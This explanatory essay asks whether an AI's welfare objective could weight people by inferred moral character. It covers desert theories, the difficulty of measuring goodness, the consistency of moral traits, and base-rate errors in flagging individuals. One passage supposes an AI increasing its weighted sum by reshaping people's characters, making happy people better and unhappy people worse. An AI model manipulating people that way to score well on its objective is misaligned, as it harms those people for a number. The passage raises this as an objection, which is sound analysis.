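# Inferring people's moral character to weight their welfare in an AI's objective: reliability, manipulation and surveillance

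## Why would an AI's objective depend on how good a person is?

Anyone who wants an artificial intelligence (AI) system to promote human welfare has to choose a rule for combining the gains and losses of different people. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. It gives every option open to a society a number, and the option with the highest number is the one to take. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on goals for AI systems, traces the appeal of these functions for developers to their likeness to the utility functions that AI systems already learn to maximise. The simplest one is a plain sum:

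W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here n is the number of people, u₁ is the welfare of the first person (how well life goes for that person), u₂ is the welfare of the second, and W is the total the AI tries to maximize. One unit of welfare adds one unit to W, whoever gets it. Other functions do treat people differently. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks options only by the welfare of the worst-off person, but it too has no term for anyone's character.

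Many people would call that a defect. Suppose a torturer enjoys his work. The plain sum subtracts the victim's pain and then adds the torturer's pleasure, at the same rate as it would add a nurse's pleasure in a day off. With enough torturers enjoying the spectacle, the total can come out in favour of torture. A character-sensitive objective changes the rate:

W = w(c₁)u₁ + w(c₂)u₂ + … + w(cₙ)uₙ

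The new symbol c₁ stands for the first person's character, meaning how morally good that person is, and w is a function that turns character into a weight. If w gives everyone a weight of 1, the formula becomes the plain sum. If a kind person has a weight of 1 and a torturer a weight of 0.5, the AI will choose 6 units of welfare for the kind person over 10 for the torturer, even though the total is smaller. The lower weight applies to everything the torturer enjoys or suffers, including a toothache, whereas a preference filter would ignore only certain wants, such as the wish to see others suffer, no matter who has them.

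No AI developer or researcher seems to have called for weighting people's welfare by their character. The developed case for doing so comes from moral philosophy. The nearest debate in AI ethics is about whose opinions an AI should learn from. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a system that acts on society's combined ethical views should include the views of serial killers and other antisocial people. He sees a case for leaving them out, as some democracies take the vote from convicted felons, but someone would have to define who is antisocial, and ideas of mental illness have changed a great deal over time. Losing a vote also differs from having one's welfare count for less, since a prisoner who cannot vote can still have a full claim to a doctor. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* covers a proposal that a very powerful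 AI should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It lists the fear that bad people will get hold of such an AI as a common reaction, but that fear is about who controls the AI, not whose welfare counts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention antisocial preferences among the known difficulties of building AI around what people want.

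### Desert-adjusted utilitarianism

Philosophers use "desert" to mean what a person deserves, as opposed to what a law or contract entitles them to. The idea that happiness should follow desert is old. *Notes to Desert* (Feldman and Skow, 2020) quotes W. D. Ross, who used "justice" to mean a distribution of happiness in proportion to merit.

Fred Feldman defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with a theory of value that takes into account what people deserve. *Adjusting utility for justice* (Feldman 1997, first published in 1995) describes a world of Haves and Have Nots. The Haves stole everything they enjoy and are cruel to the Have Nots, who have suffered all their lives and treat even the Haves with respect. Someone can now give extra goods to one group or the other, and the amount of pleasure will be the same either way.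 Simply adding up pleasure gives no reason to choose the Have Nots. On Feldman's theory, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how much the recipient gets and how much the recipient deserves. Positive desert makes a pleasure better and a pain worse, while negative desert makes a pleasure less good and a pain less bad.

The Have Nots in the example are poor and have been robbed, as well as being decent, so a reader who cared only about the worst-off would side with them too. Feldman's notion of desert also covers more than character. Arrhenius's *Desert as Fit* lists its components as a person's past share of pleasure and pain, moral worthiness, rights and legitimate claims, and conscientious effort. A character-sensitive objective keeps only moral worthiness, so some of the support for Feldman's theory does not apply to it.

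Feldman's theory also conflates two ideas, as Ingmar Persson showed in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (1997). On the merit idea, a unit of welfare counts for more when a more deserving person gets it. On the fit idea, an outcome is better the closer people come to getting what they deserve. The two ideas can conflict. Feldman values one unit of pleasure at 2 when the recipient deserves exactly one unit, and at −49 when the recipient deserves 100. That makes sense as a judgement about fit but, as Arrhenius observes, it contradicts the principle that positive desert makes a pleasure better.

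The formula with w(c) expresses the merit idea. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, motivates this idea with an example in which a factory explosion injures two workers, Amos and Boris, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither is at fault, a coin toss seems right. If Boris caused the explosion by negligence, most people would give the dose to Amos. Kagan expresses this by giving each person's benefit a culpability multiplier, which is 1 for a blameless person, perhaps 0.8 for a mildly culpable one and 0.3 for a vicious one. The size of the benefit still matters. If Tom has a multiplier of 0.6 and Larry 0.8, then 15 units for Tom count as 9 and 10 units for Larry count as 8, so it is better to help Tom.

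People whom Kagan calls moderates keep the multiplier at zero or above, so that helping a bad person never makes things worse. Retributivists allow it to fall below zero, because they believe that sufficiently vicious people deserve to suffer. An AI that gave someone a negative weight would have a reason to hurt that person without limit, since with a multiplier of −0.3 every further unit of suffering adds 0.3 to the total. Kagan expects even retributivists to reject this unlimited reason to cause suffering.

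Multipliers also go wrong at the other end of the scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and already has 100. Someone can give 10 more units to either of them. Multiplying each person's welfare by the welfare they deserve favors giving the units to Jones. Taking each person's welfare and subtracting the gap between what they have and what they deserve favors Smith.

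| Option | Total with multipliers | Total with fit |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 10 |
| Give 10 units to Smith | 2,100 | 30 |
| Give 10 units to Jones | 2,200 | 10 |

With multipliers, the extra welfare goes to Jones, who has five times what he deserves, while with fit it goes to Smith. In the fit column, each new unit below the deserved level counts double because it raises welfare by one and also closes the gap between what a person has and what he deserves by one. Above that level, each new unit adds nothing to the total because it widens the gap by as much as it raises welfare.

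This version has a flaw of its own. If two people each deserve 20 units and there are 20 to share, an even split and a split of 20 to 0 both total zero. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, found that Feldman's theory breaks two requirements. Where there is exactly enough welfare for everyone to get what they deserve, that distribution should be best, and where people are equally deserving, equal shares should be best. His repair uses exponents. For a person who receives p and deserves d, the value is

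d + (p − d)ᵏ if p is at least d, with k between 0 and 1
d − (d − p)ᵐ if p is less than d, with m greater than 1

Large shortfalls now weigh more than small ones. With m = 2, the even split in the example scores −160 and the lopsided one −360. Arrhenius objects that the formula ignores proportion, because one more unit adds the same value whether a person has 1 of a deserved 2 or 99 of a deserved 100.

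Kagan's own account keeps something of both ideas. He holds that each person deserves a particular level of welfare, which rises with their virtue. He draws this as a mountain with its peak at the deserved level, so that value falls as welfare moves away from that level in either direction. The steepness of the slopes also depends on virtue. Leaving a saint ten units short of what they deserve is worse than leaving a sinner ten units short, while ten units too many are worse in the sinner's case. A designer who found this convincing could not use a single weight per person, because the value of one more unit would depend on how much welfare the person already had.

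One objection applies to both merit and fit. In *Deservingness Transfers*, Skarsaune imagines two castaways, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice. Nobody can change their welfare, but somebody can send them books that will make the nasty one a little better and the nice one a little worse. On one leading formula, this raises the total value from 6.7 to 7.9, though neither castaway is any happier. The same thing happens with the simple weighted sum. If one person has 10 units of welfare and another has 1, moving 0.1 of weight from the unhappy person to the happy one adds 0.9 to W. An AI that could influence people's characters would therefore increase W by making happy people better, even if that made unhappy people worse. A designer could forbid such interventions, but Skarsaune doubts that a theory which judges acts only by their outcomes can add only one prohibition.

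### Character, behaviour and score

Philosophers can argue about the shape of these curves because they stipulate c, for example by saying that Boris was negligent or that Jones is virtuous. Kagan openly treats virtue as a placeholder for whatever makes people deserving. Arrhenius (2007) wrote in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice* that, to his knowledge, nobody who defended a merit-based theory had shown how to get from a ranking of people by merit to the amount of welfare each person deserves. A machine that used the fit idea would need that amount, in the same units as welfare.

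A machine has no author to tell it who is good. What it can have is a record of what people did, and a number computed from the record. Three things that the thought experiments merge then come apart:

- Character is what a person is like. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* defines it as a relatively stable and coherent body of desires and beliefs, which disposes the person to act in certain ways. Whether it adds up to a single degree of goodness is a further question.
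- Behaviour is what the person does. Only part of it leaves a trace that anyone can collect.
- The character score is the estimate that a program computes from those traces. It is the only one of these that can enter the sum.

In a case from the same paper, two equally vicious criminals each want an innocent person murdered. One orders the killing by phone. The other makes no call because he suspects that the FBI is tapping his phone. Any score based on conduct will rate the second man higher, though his character is no better. Such a score can also rate two people equally when their characters differ, as when both hand in a lost wallet but only one would have done so without a camera overhead.

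An AI has to infer people's intentions from their behaviour because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts it, "all we know of a human being's intention is their behavior". Behaviour here includes what people say about their intentions and signs such as preparations for a crime. Inferring motives from behaviour is hard even when the aim is only to learn what somebody wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not settle whether a person is pursuing their goals imperfectly or working against them, since the same choices fit both. Judging character takes at least one more inference, because it requires knowing why people want something as well as what they want.

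If s₁ is the first person's character score, the quantity that the machine maximises is therefore

W = w(s₁)u₁ + w(s₂)u₂ + … + w(sₙ)uₙ

and for each person it misses the intended objective by the difference between w(s) and w(c), multiplied by that person's welfare. The plain sum has measurement problems as well, because nobody can observe welfare directly. It has no second unknown to multiply them by.

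Using s in place of c causes four problems. The most basic is noise, because a record holds only a sample of someone's acts, and luck and circumstance affect that sample. In the choice between Tom and Larry, the machine should help Tom, whose true multiplier is 0.6, but it will help Larry instead if Tom's score gives him a multiplier below about 0.53. If weights can be negative, the same kind of error could make the machine work against the welfare of a blameless person.

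People also change their behavior when they are scored. Once a score decides whose welfare counts, everyone, good or bad, has the same motive to act in ways that raise it. The criminal with the tapped phone already behaves this way merely because he suspects that someone is listening.

Arrhenius assigns one level of desert to a whole life, which suits a philosopher comparing finished lives. An AI has to act while people are still living, and its record describes what they were like in the past, so it may not reflect that a man who was cruel at twenty is kind at fifty.

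The last problem is that the machine needs data on blameless people as well as guilty ones, because it can't prefer Amos to Boris without scoring both. To reduce noise in the scores or notice that someone has changed, a designer will need more observations of each person and more recent ones.

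## Is there such a thing as a person's overall goodness, and how steady is it?

A character score gives each person one number, which can estimate something only if a person's honesty, kindness, loyalty and so on add up to a single degree of goodness that holds steady from one occasion to the next. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask what it would take to measure this with a "moralometer". Jessie Sun, a psychologist who has done research using people's ratings of character, is more optimistic than Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, but both think that nobody is likely to build a moralometer accurate enough for general verdicts on individuals.

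### What a moralometer would have to get right

A moralometer can use fixed or flexible criteria. With fixed criteria, researchers decide in advance what to measure, such as the average of a person's compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty, or whether the person eats meat and gives to charity. With flexible criteria, researchers ask somebody "How moral is this person?" and let that judge decide what morality involves. An AI that added up points for listed acts would use fixed criteria. An AI that learned from people's judgments of their acquaintances would adopt whatever criteria those people used.

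Either way, there have to be facts about who is morally better than whom. Sun and Schwitzgebel set aside the most extreme forms of relativism and scepticism, on which not even genocide deserves universal condemnation. Milder doubts are harder to dismiss, because cultures can reasonably set different ages of sexual consent or expect different amounts of sharing with neighbours, and there may be no further fact about which is right. Moral comparisons also depend on details. Keeping a $100 windfall looks worse than giving it away, unless the money paid for a child's dental work. A fixed list can't account for this, and a judge will notice it only if he knows the family.

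The instrument also needs a correct standard of what is good. People agree about this more than one might expect. When students at two American universities rated how relevant various traits are to morality, the two sets of ratings correlated at .98. (A correlation, written r, is 1 when two measures line up perfectly and 0 when neither helps to predict the other.) But people who agree that compassion matters can still disagree about what it requires. Campaigners for and against abortion rights may each live up to their own values and judge each other's actions immoral, and Adolf Eichmann seems to have thought highly of his fellow Nazis' characters.

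Using most people's opinion as the standard would at least remove the influence of eccentric judges. The developers of Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts, did something like this by training it on common-sense judgements about 1.7 million everyday situations. But most people once accepted slavery, and Sun and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume that common sense is now free of mistakes that large. Researchers could use an ethical theory instead, but they would have to choose one, and philosophers who have spent their lives on the subject disagree about which.

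Even if everyone accepted the same list of virtues and vices, someone would still have to weigh them against each other. Tara is stingy but fair, while Nicholle is generous but plays favourites. Justin regularly helps people for selfish reasons, and Ryan has pure intentions but rarely follows through. There may be no common measure that settles which of them is better. Utilitarians have one in principle, the pleasure and pain that each act causes, but tracing the consequences is hopeless in practice. Sun and Schwitzgebel take an example from the television comedy *The Good Place*, in which a man loses four points for giving his grandmother a dozen roses, because exploited workers picked the flowers and the profits went to a racist billionaire.

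They themselves think that rough comparisons are possible but precise ones are not. Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King Jr. on any sensible weighting, and firing a devoted employee unjustly is worse than telling a fib to get out of washing the dishes. But a character-sensitive objective needs numbers, so rough comparisons are not enough. In the earlier choice between Tom and Larry, Tom's true multiplier was 0.6, and the AI helped the right man only if it estimated that multiplier at above about 0.53. If virtues allow only rough comparison, no scale could support a distinction that fine.

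Finally, a score has to mean the same thing for everybody. Flexible criteria fail here because judges count different virtues. Suppose Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho, who is purer and more respectful of authority. A judge who counts only compassion and fairness will put Abigail first, while a judge who counts all four virtues may put Chien-Ho first. Fixed criteria have a similar problem, even though they look more even-handed, because $10 from a poor donor is a bigger sacrifice than $10 from a rich one. They can also depart from what anybody would recognise as goodness. A strictly utilitarian list ranks a man who is unpleasant to everyone around him but saves two lives a year through donations above a woman who is extremely kind to her family and gives nothing.

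None of this proves that overall goodness does not exist. Researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education, occupation and wealth without supposing that a hidden "status" causes people's incomes. Sun and Schwitzgebel allow that overall goodness could be a similar summary, in which case honesty and kindness need not go together. But a designer who wanted such a summary would have to choose how to weight the virtues and measure each one separately. It therefore matters how closely the virtues are connected, because if a single disposition lies behind both honesty and kindness, observing some virtues would help predict the others.

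### Where the readings would come from

The easiest method is to ask people about themselves. They have access to their own motives and have observed all of their own behavior, but they also like to think well of themselves. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every good trait in the questionnaire, including honesty and kindness, except for obeying the law.

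If everyone exaggerated their own goodness by the same amount, self-ratings would still rank people correctly. But bad people may exaggerate more. A man who knows little about sexism may sincerely believe that he has none, while a woman who understands it better, and is less sexist as a result, notices traces of it in herself. Their self-ratings would then rank him above her. How often this happens is an open question.

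People also answer differently when something depends on their answers. Job applicants scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on sincerity and 0.86 higher on fairness than people who took the same personality questionnaire for research. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.) Even without a job at stake, self-described virtue is partly genuine and partly reputation management, according to *Being good to look good*, a set of studies on reputation. It also found that people who claim a strong moral character may judge others more harshly than themselves.

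Friends, partners and colleagues have less to gain from a flattering rating than the person being rated. But they tend to rate people higher than people rate themselves, partly because people pick informants who like them. Sun and Schwitzgebel say the ideal informant knows the person well but does not particularly like them. Such informants are hard to find, and each would still see only part of the person's life. A colleague may know how someone treats customers but not how he treats his children. Dishonesty is especially easy to miss, because an informant has to know the truth to catch a lie.

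Observing what people do avoids relying on flattering descriptions of them, but their motives can still be unclear. A bank record can show that someone donated $2,000 without showing why. Keeping money is also hard to interpret. Carlson and Crockett (2024) found that 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main motive for keeping a bonus payment they could have donated, so a researcher who scored them as selfish would have mistaken need for selfishness. The acts that are easiest to observe may also reveal the least. Researchers can ask almost anyone to report a coin toss for money in a laboratory game, but it is doubtful whether lying to an experimenter shows much about the rest of a person's conduct. Donating a kidney or killing someone may show a lot, but both are too rare to distinguish among the 90% or more of people who are morally typical.

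Genetic tests, brain scans and hormone levels are harder to fake, but Sun and Schwitzgebel consider all existing biological measures too indirect or too noisy to show how good an individual is. They expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future.

They are more hopeful about narrower aims. Researchers can measure single behaviours, such as giving to charity, and to some extent single virtues, such as compassion, or how someone behaves in one role. They can also measure how well a person keeps to five specified duties, provided they call the result duty-keeping and not goodness. Ratings by friends are a good measure of what those friends think of a person, and noisy measures can be used to compare groups. A narrow measure may be enough for an employer who wants to know whether someone will be honest at work, but it does not establish how much that person's welfare should count to an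 AI.

Sun and Schwitzgebel expect any practical measure of overall goodness to have at best a small to medium correlation with actual goodness. They are less worried about measuring well-being, the other quantity in the weighted sum. Philosophers also disagree about what well-being is, but questionnaires based on rival theories tend to give similar results, and people have less reason to lie about their well-being.

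### Do people behave consistently?

Besides the doubts about defining and measuring goodness, there is an older doubt about whether people have steady moral traits. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren some 33 tests of behaviour, which included chances to cheat on a school test and at a game. Children who cheated in one situation were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with correlations between single tests of about .20. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of .20 would mean that 60% of those who cheated on one also cheated on the other, compared with 40% of those who had been honest on the first.

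This was a problem for the idea of character because philosophers usually expect more of a virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes virtues as dispositions that last and show themselves across a wide range of conditions. By that definition, someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers is not honest.

Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behaviour depends too much on the situation for broad personality traits to predict it well. Experiments seemed to support him. John Darley and Daniel Batson found that students at a seminary were much less likely to stop for a man slumped in a doorway if they were late for an appointment. Stanley Milgram got ordinary people to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks by having an experimenter tell them to continue. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John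 Doris drew the general conclusion that, to put it crudely, "people typically lack character". If this position, called situationism, is right, a character score mostly reflects the situations in which the AI observed people.

Part of the situationist case rests on confusing a situation's effect on average behavior with its effect on the differences between people. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, point out that a powerful situation is not in itself evidence against steady traits. Suppose that being late halves everybody's willingness to help. One person goes from helping on eight occasions out of ten to helping on four, and another goes from four to two. Lateness has a large effect on both, but the first person still helps twice as often as the second. A weight based on how people compare with one another needs only this relative steadiness.

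The low correlations are harder to explain away, since they do concern differences between people. In *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983), J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley replied that a single test is a poor measure of anything, just as a single question is a poor exam. When they looked at Hartshorne and May's altruism tests together, the pooled result correlated .61 with the children's reputation for altruism. Because the tests and the reputations came from different sources, the correlation most likely reflects something about the children.

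### What pooling can and cannot do

Psychologists can calculate how much pooling helps. Suppose each test result is the sum of a steady part, which is the same for a given child every time, and a chance part that is new every time. Call the share of the differences between children that comes from the steady part r. Chance then accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k tests leaves the steady part as it was but divides the chance part by k, because lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel. In the average, then, the steady share is r divided by r + (1 − r)/k. Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

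reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Under these assumptions, r is also the correlation between any two single tests, so the formula can use Hartshorne and May's figure of .20 for r. With five tests, it gives (5 × .20) / (1 + 4 × .20) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ .56.

| Observations per person | Reliability if r = .20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 |
| 16 | .80 |
| 36 | .90 |
| 76 | .95 |

So a character score can be very reliable despite the correlation that led psychologists to give up on character, as long as it draws on dozens of observations of each person. The returns diminish quickly. Going from one observation to 16 adds .60 to the reliability, while going from 36 to 76 adds only .05.

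The formula also assumes that chance errors are independent. If all thirty-six observations of a man come from the week of his divorce, that week's events could affect every one of them. Averaging will not remove this influence, so the score will be less reliable than the table suggests.

A highly reliable score can still be invalid. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from something steady, which need not be goodness. Suppose an AI scores generosity by counting donations, and half of the steady differences in giving come from generosity and the other half from having money to spare, with the two unrelated. With r = .20 and 36 observations, the score has a reliability of .90, but only .45 of the differences between people's scores reflect generosity. With a million observations, the reliability is practically 1, but the share that reflects generosity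 is still only .50. Pooling observations averages out luck but keeps the effects of anything as steady as character, including people's wealth, their health and the people they spend time with.

More recent studies have found more consistency than Hartshorne and May did. A handbook chapter, *Moral Character* (2025), describes one by Meindl and colleagues, in which college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness several times a day for nine days. Reports of the same trait at different times on the same day correlated at .35 to .74, and averages from one half of the study correlated at .66 to .97 with averages from the other half. The chapter concludes that radical scepticism about moral traits no longer has much support. However, these figures all come from self-reports, so some of the consistency may reflect how generously each student tended to rate themselves.

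### Recording everyday behaviour

*Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) used recordings of daily life to avoid relying on self-report. Doris is the philosopher who had earlier written that people typically lack character. In the study, 186 people carried a small recorder for one or two weekends, and it switched on for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes. Research assistants coded the 19,063 clips that contained speech for 14 kinds of behaviour, seven good, such as apologising and showing sympathy, and seven bad, such as blaming and being condescending. The participants knew that assistants would code their daily behaviour, but they were not told that the study was about morality.

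Differences between people were fairly steady. For 73 healthy adults who wore the recorder on two weekends about ten weeks apart, the average correlation between the weekends was .52. For 11 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who wore it four weeks apart, it was .47, although that group is too small to show much. The correlation also varied widely by behaviour. Among the 73 adults, it was .84 for apologising, .05 for expressing gratitude and .01 for bragging.

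For comparison, the researchers counted words with no moral content, including articles and prepositions. The average correlations for these words were .45 among the healthy adults and .26 among the patients, so moral behaviour was at least as steady as the use of words like "the" and "of". This is good evidence against the strongest form of situationism. However, a steady score does not necessarily measure goodness, since a score based on prepositions would be about as reliable.

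Some of the steadiness may come from the assistants who coded the clips rather than from the participants. Three assistants coded each clip, and in the group of 73 they agreed poorly about offers of help and support (.27, where 1 would be perfect). Yet help was among the steadiest behaviours in that group, with a correlation of .83 between weekends. The same assistants coded both weekends for any given participant, so an assistant who was quick to hear an offer of help would have raised that participant's count both times. Differences between assistants would then look like differences between participants. A machine that coded everyone in the same way would avoid this problem, but it could make consistent mistakes of its own, for example about people whose accents it handled badly.

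The fixed list of behaviours is also open to question, because it counts pessimism as morally bad. One of the researchers' examples of pessimism is the remark "I doubt this medication will help." Over half of the participants were women with breast cancer or their partners. Many people would see nothing immoral in a patient saying this, and the patient might be right.

Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that a microphone cannot pick up silent cheating or reveal why somebody apologised. The study also did not directly test whether people behave alike in different situations. A person's circumstances may be the same from one weekend to the next. Someone who spends every Saturday with a difficult relative will probably complain more than someone who spends it with friends, and will probably still do so ten weeks later.

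### Do the people around someone agree?

People who know a person have seen far more of his behaviour than any recorder has. If they independently agree about his character, their agreement presumably reflects something real about him. Helzer and colleagues tested for such agreement with 173 people, some students and the rest from the area around Winston-Salem, North Carolina. These participants rated their own fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance, moral concern and general morality, and 493 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances rated them on the same traits.

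On global moral character, people's ratings of themselves correlated at .36 with an informant's ratings of them, and the ratings of two informants who judged the same person correlated at .24. Informants agreed much more in the community sample (.36) than in the student sample (.08), where agreement was too low to distinguish from none. Both samples were small, so neither estimate is precise. If extra informants agree no better than the existing ones, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of .80 would require about seven informants for a community member and 46 for a student.

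Agreement was also low on compassion and honesty, which an AI would need to judge if it gave more weight to the welfare of kind and honest people. People and their informants agreed most about temperance (.42), which covers matters like overindulgence, and least about compassion (.15). Two informants hardly agreed about honesty (.09). Agreement was lower for traits that were highly desirable or lay mainly in a person's thoughts and intentions.

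To check whether informants agreed only because they all liked the person, Helzer and colleagues adjusted for how much informants said they liked the person. The correlations barely changed. They also doubted that informants were repeating the person's self-descriptions, because agreement should then have been highest for the most desirable traits. They take the results as evidence that character exists. That seems fair for the community sample, though each rating could still be mostly wrong about the person.

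The ratings make goodness look fairly unified. The six traits correlated with each other at .45 on average, and a single general factor accounted for 57% of the differences in them. In the recordings by Bollich and colleagues, moral behaviours correlated with each other at only .26 on average, ignoring sign. The two studies covered different people and different qualities, and counts of rare behaviours are noisy, so the gap may not mean much. But Sun and Schwitzgebel raise the possibility that people overestimate how closely the virtues go together. Someone who knows that a colleague is kind may assume that she is honest too, and a score trained on that person's ratings would contain the same assumption.

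Bollich, one of the researchers behind the earlier recordings, later compared ratings with behaviour in her dissertation, *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (2016). She had 216 students wear recorders for several days and report how often they did things like expressing gratitude or sympathy. Up to five peers also reported on each student, 982 peers in all. The students' and peers' reports agreed moderately with each other, but neither matched the recordings well.

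One explanation is that students and peers share a mistaken picture of how grateful the students are, perhaps because friends accept each other's accounts of themselves. If so, a score made from ratings is invalid. Another is that a few days of short recordings may be a poor sample of how grateful a person usually is, in which case a score made from recordings needs many more of them. Either way, a designer cannot treat agreement between raters as proof that they are right.

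Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, used two samples totalling 458 participants to divide impressions of moral character into what people and their informants both saw, what only the person saw, and what only others saw. They also accounted for positivity, the tendency to rate everything favourably. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, the shared view explained less than a fifth of the overall impression in the first sample, while people's private views of themselves explained about a quarter. What only others saw explained much less, and positivity had a strong influence throughout.

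The shared view did carry some information about behaviour. Participants who were more moral on the shared view gave more money in a laboratory game, and other people respected them more. They also tended to score higher on personality measures of conscientiousness, honesty and humility. A score that isolated the shared view would therefore be better than one that averaged everyone's opinions, although one game with small sums of money is a narrow test. To isolate the shared view, the designer would need ratings from both the person and people who know them well, and the person would have to rate themselves honestly while knowing what the score was for.

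## How often would a judgement about one person's character or intentions be wrong?

An AI that weights welfare by character has to score each person, and a score that correlates fairly well with character across a group can still be wrong about many of the people in it. In one kind of experiment, psychologists can calculate how many people are misjudged, because they know in advance how often an honest person will look like a liar.

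### Lying about a die

The participant rolls a die in private and reports whether it landed on a chosen number, such as four. Saying "yes" usually earns a few euros, and saying "no" earns nothing. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, since anyone may have been lucky. But a fair die lands on four only one time in six, so if half of a large group claims a four, many of them are lying.

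Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, use a simple model of this task. Let p be the chance of winning honestly, and let d be the probability that a person will say "yes" whatever the die shows. There are two ways to get a "yes". Either the person would have said it anyway, which has probability d, or the person is honest and really won, which has probability (1 − d)p. So

P(yes) = d + (1 − d)p

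The experimenter knows p and can count the people who say "yes", so d is the only unknown. If half the group says "yes" and p is one in six, d is 40%.

The experimenter can work out from this how many people would lie, but not which ones. Suppose that 160 people play a version with a one-in-four chance of winning, and that a quarter of them, 40 people, would lie. All 40 claim a win, as do the 30 of the 120 honest players who really win. That makes 70 claims, 57% of them from people who would lie. An AI that lowered the weight of everyone who claimed a win would penalise 30 honest people along with the 40 dishonest ones. Ten of those 40 also really won, so they told the truth and did nothing wrong. They should be cleared if the score measures conduct, but not if it measures character.

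More rolls would help, for the same reason that pooling observations does. If dishonest players lied every time, the chance that a claimant was dishonest would rise to 84% after two claims in a row and 96% after three. But many people cheat only a little, which makes them harder to distinguish from honest players.

Another way to identify liars is by their personality. Heck and his co-researchers reanalysed 16 studies with a total of 5,002 responses and estimated that about 26% of people were prepared to lie. The trait that predicted lying was Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Participants rated themselves on it by answering ten questions. The odds ratio was 0.53, so a person who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly half the odds of lying (the chance that they would lie divided by the chance that they would not). Among people one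 standard deviation below the average, 38% would lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above it.

This is a strong result by the standards of personality research. It was no weaker when at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the die roll, so people were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers. Other broad personality traits added little or nothing to the prediction. An organisation could reduce cheating among thousands of people by choosing high scorers, at least if nobody faked the questionnaire.

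It's much less useful for judging one person. Among low scorers, 62% would not lie. The model gave 92% of participants a less than even chance of lying, so the best guess about nearly everyone is "honest", even though about a quarter are not. Suppose an AI compares someone one standard deviation below the average with someone one standard deviation above it. In 58% of such pairs, both would lie or neither would. In 32%, only the low scorer would lie. In 9%, only the high scorer would lie, so the AI would favour the wrong person.

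The questionnaire is more informative when combined with the participant's claim. If the chance of winning is one in four, a low scorer who claims to have won has a 71% chance of being someone who would lie, and a high scorer who makes the same claim has a 41% chance. Judgements based on these figures would still often be wrong, and the figures only cover lying for a few euros to an experimenter whom the participant will never meet again.

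### Rare traits

The traits that make it tempting to discount someone's welfare, such as enjoying cruelty, are presumably found in far fewer than a quarter of people, and accusations are more likely to be wrong when a trait is rarer.

Suppose that 1% of people have such a trait and that a test is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the trait and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 do not have it, but the test is wrong about a tenth of them and flags 990. Of the 1,080 people it flags, only 90 have the trait, which is about 8%. In general, if b is the base rate and a is the test's accuracy in both groups,

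share of flagged people who have the trait = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

| Base rate | Flagged people who have the trait (90% accurate test) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

If 1% of people have a trait, a test would have to be right 99% of the time for even half of the people it flags to have it. A test's overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because assuming that nobody has the trait would be right for 99% of people, while the 90% test is right for only 90%.

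An AI could use the probability itself instead of turning a test result into a verdict. Suppose a cruel person should have a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1. Someone whom the test flags has an 8% chance of being cruel, so their expected weight is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96. This is the correct weight for an AI that maximises the expected value of the weighted sum. Using it spares the 990 innocent people who were flagged from losing half their weight, but the 90 cruel people also keep nearly all of theirs. The designer can therefore either punish many innocent people to reach a few guilty ones, or allow for the uncertainty and get a result very close to the plain sum. This would change only if the evidence were much better or the vice much more common.

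### Predicting arrests

Courts in the United States already use scores for individuals when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. One widely used tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Those two questions concern the defendant's family and friends, so even an accurate score would not measure the defendant's character. Unlike a character score, though, a COMPAS score can be checked against an outcome, because researchers can wait two years and see whether the police arrest the person again.

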